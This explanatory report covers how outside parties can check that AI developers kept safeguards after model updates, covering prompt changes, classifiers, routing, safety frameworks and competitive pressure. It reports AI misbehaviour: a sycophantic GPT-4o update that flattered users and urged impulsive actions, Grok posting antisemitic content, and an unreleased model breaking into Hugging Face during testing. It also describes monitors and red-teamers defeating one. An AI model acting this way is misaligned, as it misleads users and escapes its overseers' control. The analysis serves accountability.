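# How outside parties can verify that AI developers kept safety measures in place after model updates

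## What can change in an AI system after its release?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Before releasing one, a company usually tests it for dangerous abilities and harmful answers and publishes the results in a document called a system card. The company keeps changing the product after release. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it within a year (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

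Any such change can weaken a safeguard, which here means any measure against harm from a model, such as safety training, written rules, filters, monitoring or limits on who may use it. Researchers, auditors, regulators, customers and journalists all have reasons to ask whether the safeguards survived. These are outside parties, meaning the developer does not control them. They can rarely examine the change directly.

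The product people call "the model" has several parts, and the developer can replace most of them separately. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model itself, changes to the system around it (instructions, filters, search, tools, routing), and differences between the apps and interfaces through which people reach it. The paper notes that governance frameworks deal mainly with the model itself, although many changes happen elsewhere.

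### How retraining changes the weights

The core of an AI system is its weights, billions of numbers that turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A first round of training on an enormous body of text sets their values. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably help users or refuse requests. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to do both, and most major updates repeat this step.

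OpenAI describes two training steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the company shows the model a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or existing models, and adjusts the weights to make similar responses more likely. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely. Different signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and whether users like it.

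The weights given to the reward signals matter as much as the signals themselves. In the simplest case the total reward is a weighted sum, R = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …, where each r is the rating from one signal and each a is that signal's weight. In an invented example, a user holds a false belief about a medicine, and answers are rated for accuracy and user approval. An answer that corrects the user scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for approval, while one that agrees scores 0.4 and 1. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for approval, the correction earns 0.84 and the agreement 0.52, so training favours the correction. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the totals become 0.52 and 0.76, and training favours agreement even though the accuracy signal itself has not changed. OpenAI believes that its GPT-4o update of April 2025 became sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, partly because new signals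 weakened the influence of an old one in roughly this way.

A change of tone can also affect safety behaviour more directly, because a model's tone is not separate from the rest of its behaviour. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) suspected that warm human writing tends to avoid contradicting people, so a model trained to be warm would learn to avoid it too. They rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then fine-tuned five models on the result. On questions about medicine, general facts, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the originals'. The gap grew to about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models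 on the same conversations in a cold, terse style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better.

The warm models refused a standard set of harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer that tested only refusals would have missed the change. The effect went in the same direction in all five models, but its size in a commercial update is harder to predict because companies add reinforcement learning that may counteract it.

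Developers sometimes retrain a model to refuse fewer requests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and trained it to refuse fewer of the riskier security requests, which can help both attackers and defenders. Only vetted users can access it. This restriction partly replaces the missing refusals, so if OpenAI loosened it, the weights would offer less protection than the general model's. Developers also change weights to save money, by storing the numbers at lower precision (quantization) or by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation). Either method can unintentionally change the model's behaviour.

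### The parts around the weights

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. The developer can edit it without retraining the model, and the next reply will reflect the new wording. If a rule exists only in the prompt, such as an instruction to handle a topic with care, deleting that line removes the rule.

Changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, caused problems three times in 2025. In February, users found a line telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a recent hire from OpenAI and said the company had reverted the change at once. On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white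 genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, called the change unauthorized and conceded that it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts publicly on GitHub from then on.

The worst episode began on 7 July, when an update to related code restored old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI experimented with the instructions and narrowed the cause to a few lines. These included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to repeat hate speech already in the thread and to set aside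 its core values to engage the user.

Ian Bicking, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026), argued that a prompt tweak alone could not push other companies' models into Nazism, and that xAI's looser approach to safety must have left Grok open to it. The two explanations are compatible, because a model with weak safety training depends more on its prompt to prevent such output. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the warmth study, offers controlled evidence that prompts matter. Two unmodified models made more errors when given a system prompt asking for warmth. The increase was less consistent than after fine-tuning, but it reached 12 and 14 points when users voiced false beliefs.

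Classifiers are programs that screen what goes into the model or what comes out. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, runs them on every request to its Claude Fable models, and many of the requests they block go to a less capable model instead. Updates mostly change how strict the classifiers are, which doesn't require changing the model's weights. A looser classifier raises fewer false alarms but lets more dangerous requests through. Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 after release and acknowledged that it would flag harmless coding work more often, and in August 2026 the company described further tuning of its biology filters. Users may not notice that a filter is acting on their request. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first released Fable 5 with hidden limits on help with building frontier language models, then apologized and made them visible.

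Retrieval and tools let a model search the web, read files or run code. Connecting a new tool gives the same weights new ways to do harm, which the safety tests may not have covered. Retrieval can also change a model's behaviour when the developer has changed nothing. In July 2025 xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and answered "MechaHitler", because it had found a meme about Grok calling itself that a few days earlier. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison records that xAI addressed both problems by editing the prompt, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

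Routing determines which model answers a request, and it can serve as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sends suspicious traffic meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. If an update raises the level of suspicion needed to reroute a request, more risky requests reach the stronger model. Routing faults can also go unnoticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak and escaped detection for weeks.

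The outermost part is the product surface, the route by which a person or program reaches the model, such as a chatbot app or an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests). Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, although both serve the same OpenAI models. Monitoring can also depend on the surface. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes checks for misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra during agent work, but only for "supported" requests on one of the company's interfaces. A customer who moves from one surface to another may therefore lose a safeguard without any update, and a test on the API provides little evidence about the app.

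### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

Developers let customers request a model by snapshot or by alias. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a stable name that the developer can point to a different snapshot at any time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` points to the model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI tells customers to expect that model to change regularly.

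A model's name alone does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Users have to read Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* to learn that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, explains that snapshots let customers lock in a version, but the only snapshot it lists is undated and has the same name as the model.

Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind a snapshot's identifier, but it reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities). It expects the differences in behaviour to be minor. However, the router and the classifiers can act as safeguards, so safeguards can change even when a customer pins a snapshot.

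A silent update is a change that affects a system's behaviour and that the developer has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. Abraham and Bucknall, who built a scorecard of developers' disclosure around this idea, include undisclosed changes to classifiers and routing rules, even when the model's weights stay the same. An update that keeps the model's name is not silent if the developer discloses it in this way. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept both names, announced the fix and advised customers to rerun their own evaluations. Earlier that year, Anthropic was less open about some changes to Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune describes a wave of complaints from developers who said that quiet changes had made the tool worse.

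### What an outside party can see

How much anyone can check depends on their access. Most people have black-box access, which means they send inputs and read the text that comes back. Some APIs also return the probability the model assigned to each token, which researchers call grey-box access. Suppose an update lowers the chance that a model refuses a certain request from 90% to 80%, and that the refusal shows in the first token. With probabilities, an outsider can read the shift almost directly. With text alone, they have to repeat the request many times, and even a hundred tries before the update and a hundred after would give a difference of only about two standard errors, which is weak evidence. Chauvin and colleagues note that only a fraction of public services offer probabilities. GPT-6 Astra does not offer them.

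An outsider with access to the weights, called white-box access, can run the model on their own machines, examine its internal workings and compare the weights of two versions number by number. Anybody can do this if the developer publishes the weights. But the weights do not contain the system prompt, the classifiers or the router, so even a full copy leaves much of the deployed system unexamined.

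Internal records, including logs of which version ran when, unpublished test results and approvals of changes, provide some of the information that a system's outputs can't. Access to these records, the model's weights and staff is called inside access. For example, the public couldn't have learned from Grok's replies that its May 2025 change bypassed review, and knows this because xAI chose to disclose it.

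### The three claims to check

The question of whether safeguards survived an update breaks down into three claims, each of which calls for different evidence.

- **Same system:** the system that users reach is the one the developer tested.
- **Same safe behaviour:** the system still behaves at least as safely as it did in those tests.
- **Rules followed:** the developer kept to its own commitments, for instance to retest after a major change or to publish its prompts.

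In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If that is right, an inspector who compared only the weights would have found the same model as before, because the change was in the instructions around it. xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts, yet Willison could not find the line about political correctness anywhere in the published history. Publishing that line would have kept the promise but would not have changed what Grok posted. xAI could also have broken its promise while Grok behaved well, if the unpublished lines had been harmless.

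## What have developers promised, and have they kept to it?

Developers make their main promises about dangerous models in safety frameworks, published policies on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the major American AI companies promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow such policies. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, these policies typically cover when to run tests, when to halt development and how to update the policy itself.

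Frameworks cover only some of a product's safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A chatbot that flatters its users or praises Hitler falls well below the framework's threshold for severe harm.

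### What an update obliges a developer to do

OpenAI's framework covers a release or an update if the system might plausibly reach one of the capability thresholds and no earlier safeguards report deals with the risks that come with it. This includes every frontier model meant for release. It also includes significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if they make the earlier reports inapplicable. Incremental updates are covered if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model that it has already judged to be below the danger level, the new version ordinarily needs no further safety measures. If it is unclear whether the framework applies, an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, decides.

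The trigger for testing is therefore mostly a gain in capability. But an update can weaken a safeguard without making the model more capable, as happened when OpenAI's new reward signals made GPT-4o sycophantic. An update of that kind would probably not trigger the tests. The framework does commit OpenAI to reviewing its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected, but that commitment includes no schedule for seeking such evidence.

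OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach its High danger level, and during development as well for those that reach Critical. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate for Critical models, the framework requires it to "halt further development". OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments", with redactions where necessary, so smaller updates may have no public test results.

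Google's trigger for evaluating updates looks broader. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes a promise to evaluate any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", though someone at Google still has to decide what is material. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a deployment decision. They credited Meta with a more detailed account of how it identifies risks, but asked it to make its thresholds measurable and to set up audits of its framework.

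Developers also reserve the right to change their commitments. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor. Outsiders can easily check only the acknowledgement. OpenAI's leadership can also reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants removed.

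Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The company says it will update the text as its "processes and regulatory requirements change". It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). An outsider who wants to hold the company to a promise first has to find out which document contains it.

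### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed clause

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests and the company therefore could not rule out that it had reached that level.

A table in the Preparedness Framework lists the risks and required safeguards that come with a High rating. One required safeguard is protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model itself causes harm, for instance by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The safeguard entry has no further condition, but the risk column describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

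OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. But it also conceded that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as the TerminalBench benchmark. OpenAI was monitoring the model's use inside the company, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal risks. If the clause applied, OpenAI had probably not met it.

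*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. The group said this also violated SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. It argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, since its less advanced predecessor already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said the model had been through the company's full testing and governance process, and that neither the substitute tests nor the company's experts had found long-range autonomy. California's Attorney General would not say whether an investigation was under way.

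Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. According to Gallagher, who writes from the Midas Project's perspective, the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The wording seems to favor the critics, because the list of required safeguards has no autonomy condition. But a second table in the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published its interpretation together with the model that depended on it. No independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

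### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the older tests

A developer can also avoid new tests by treating an updated model as the same model. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons at length before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own system card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that users had access to an unannounced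 frontier model for seven days.

The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it, because longer reasoning can raise a score without any change to the weights. Gallagher also gives no score for the previous version of Deep Think, which would be a fairer comparison than Gemini 3 Pro. Still, Google's clause depends on performance, so a large enough gain would call for new evaluations even if the weights were the same.

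Google may still have kept to the clause. As Gallagher quotes it, the clause promises evaluations, and Google says it ran some. A promise to test is weaker than a promise to publish the results, because without them nobody outside the company can tell what the tests covered or which model Google tested.

OpenAI reused older tests for GPT-5.3-Codex but disclosed this in the system card, so readers can at least decide how much weight to give the results. Before release, outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the Safety Reasoner, a program that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous cyber content. They ran these attacks on earlier models, from GPT-5.2-thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex. They found six prompts that defeated the monitor on every example they were given, and 132 cases in which it failed to block something it should have. OpenAI noted that the newer model could change some results,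 "but likely not significantly", and that it had altered the monitor's configuration a few times during the testing.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would put certain safeguards in place or pause development. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause when Anthropic could not meet the required standard.

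Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors carried on. He said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted by Gallagher, though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

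Kaplan's reason is competition, and critics had expected it. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate limits on returns. Karnofsky's reason matters more for verification. Developers run the tests themselves, and a severe penalty for crossing a threshold gives them a motive to find that no model has crossed it. A softer rule might therefore lead developers to test more honestly, but it also gives outsiders less to hold the company to when the results are bad.

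Anthropic has kept revising its policy. METR's archive, *Published company policies*, lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more since February 2026, the latest numbered 3.4. The revisions up to early June do not seem to have restored the pledge, because the Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June, still recommended in its index that Anthropic reverse the "walk-back".

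Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and objects that it defines risk levels without tying binding safeguards to them. An auditor would learn rather little by confirming that Anthropic had followed this document.

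When a developer rewrites its safety rules, it also becomes harder to tell whether it followed them. A company that drops a promise before it comes due has not broken it, and can truthfully report full compliance with the current rules. To judge the company's conduct, an outsider has to know which version was in force on the day of each release.

### How outside reviewers rate the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do.

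For its index, the institute collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results on nine companies and sent them a survey, which five answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the domains within their expertise and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains, so the quality of a company's framework makes up a sixth of its overall score.

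| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The panel has known leanings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have been prominent in voicing concern. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is founder and president of Encode, whose general counsel had publicly criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. A different panel might well have graded more generously. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers, since anyone can compare the old and new texts.

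Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalizes open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so the businesses that use them decide how to deploy them and can add the safety controls they need. The objection is fair for indicators based on the assumption that one company runs the whole product. It is weaker as a response to the poor grade for Mistral's framework, because a developer that publishes weights can still explain which dangers it tested for before release.

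The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its grades therefore depend at least as much on what companies disclose as on what they do.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each company on each criterion, so readers can check any judgment against the framework's text. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

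Low scores may be natural for a young field measured against industries with decades of practice, so the researchers also scored an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would reach 54%, three times the median, which means that much of the shortfall is in practices at least one competitor already follows. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

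Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Promises worded this way are hard to break, and so hard to verify. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The scores are based on what companies wrote in 2025, before Anthropic's version 3.0, and the researchers caution that documented commitments may not match what companies do.

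### When a revision is legitimate

Stelling and colleagues found that some of the revisions they examined made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification, but they recognize that frameworks have to change. People improved the rules for aviation and nuclear power by learning from accidents, whereas AI developers have to anticipate capabilities that nobody has seen yet. Attackers find new methods, and a safeguard that worked in testing may fail in use, so the rules may need updating even when a model stays the same. A company that never revised its framework would still be relying on its guesses from 2023. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, thinks the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards in advance.

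OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework is a mixed example. The company stopped treating persuasion as a tracked category, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In the same revision, OpenAI made AI self-improvement its own tracked category. It published a change log explaining that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address persuasion through usage policies and its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Critics can object that OpenAI also wrote that definition, but the log does show what the company removed and added, and why. Stelling and colleagues argue that without such a log, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has adapted its framework or weakened it.

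Events in summer 2026 gave OpenAI a stronger reason to revise its safety rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin also reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development.

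In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Classifiers now inspected a model's internal activity at every token and passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The company also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. In this case, the revision would put in writing stricter practices than the old version contained.

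In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met that threshold for cybersecurity, and still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for written, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe, and said that a framework to codify them was in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out measures for each stage from research to release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework since.

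OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, so the missing update may not count as a broken promise. But without it, the rule about halting development is hard to apply. The April 2025 text requires a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, some Astra training and evaluations continued under the new security requirements while many other workloads stayed paused. The framework did not yet contain a Critical standard, so it was up to OpenAI to decide whether those requirements amounted to one.

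Outsiders can more easily judge the purpose of a revision when the developer explains it and makes it before releasing a model that benefits from it. OpenAI explained its reading of the GPT-5.3-Codex clause only when it released the model. Anthropic gave reasons for version 3.0 of its framework, which the Future of Life Institute credits with commitments to third-party audits. But Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, a limit that outsiders could have cited.

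### Checking the text itself

Outsiders can check edits to a framework without the developer's help, as long as somebody saved the old version. METR's archive has successive editions of Anthropic's policy. AGORA, a policy database, has an entry for the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, so outsiders can trace what OpenAI changed in 2025.

Given two copies of a policy, a program can compare them sentence by sentence and mark what the developer added, removed or altered. ConductAtlas, a public tracker, does this for 844 policy documents and emails the differences to subscribers. The program finds every change in wording, including trivial ones. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) records an edit to the framework, flagged on 21 July 2026, in which OpenAI replaced a reference to an article about teenagers and AI with a different reference. In September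 ConductAtlas reported that three of eight sentences had been modified, but the changes were a missing title, a loading indicator and some rearranged links.

A page of eight sentences is evidently the web page that presents the framework, and the framework is a separate PDF. A tracker that saves only the page could miss changes to the PDF. Anyone relying on a tracker should check which file it saves and how often, because it cannot detect an edit that the developer makes and reverses between saves.

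Judging whether a change matters requires knowledge of the subject. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard includes such judgments, listing apparent violations as well as edits. The Midas Project is a campaigning group, so its entries deserve the same scrutiny as the companies' replies.

A perfect record of the frameworks' text would have missed much of what happened in 2026. OpenAI narrowed what its misalignment clause covers through a note in a system card, without changing the framework's wording. The Deep Think dispute was about how Google applied its clause, which comparing versions of the text cannot reveal. In August OpenAI tightened its monitoring and announced the change in a blog post. A tracker can show what a developer had promised on a given date, but not whether the developer ran the promised tests, which model it tested, or whether the filters described in a system card are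 still switched on.

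## How does competition for users affect safeguards?

A developer can lose users because of its safeguards. People may find a chatbot less pleasant if it refuses their requests, adds warnings or contradicts them, and they can switch to a competitor in minutes. A company that competes for users therefore has a reason to loosen its safeguards, and it can also do so unintentionally.

User preferences influence both how a model is trained and whether it is released. In training, a developer can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Before release, it can run an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in these tests. If users prefer flattery and dislike warnings, training will produce more flattery and fewer warnings, and the A/B test will favour the version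 that went furthest in that direction. The test is unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measures the same preferences that caused it.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how usage figures gained influence at OpenAI. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that this was controversial because researchers asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

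Competitors add to the pressure on safeguards by attracting the users who leave. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, while ChatGPT's usage levelled off. It also reports that people used ChatGPT less after OpenAI made it less sycophantic, and that users in question sessions with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed most upset that the chatbot refused harmless requests. The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. But OpenAI's own safety framework also reflects this pressure, since it lets the company lower some safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them.

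### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user approval overriding other evidence. The company combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these ratings helped weaken the older signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

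Most of OpenAI's checks gave good results. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and users in the A/B test liked it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discourages it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed such a test in 2022.

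Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable figures and released the update because users had responded well to it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The New York Times reports that OpenAI made many candidate versions and that the one that did best in A/B testing was called HH internally. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the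 formal tests. An outsider would need the Slack messages and the record of the launch decision to find out.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. On Sunday night the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, people using GPT-4o in ChatGPT could have encountered three systems under the same name: the old version, the new version, and the new version with an edited prompt.

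The rollback did not fully restore the safeguard. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes to let volunteers try a version early. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates from then on and to list their known limitations. Outsiders can read the announcements, but they can't tell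 from ChatGPT's answers whether a tester's doubts have blocked a release since then.

### The "Code Orange" memo

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

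In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees with access to the message, report that Turley described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues. Customers could now choose a friendlier personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. In early December, Altman raised the alert to "code red" over Gemini's growth and told staff to delay other projects and concentrate on ChatGPT.

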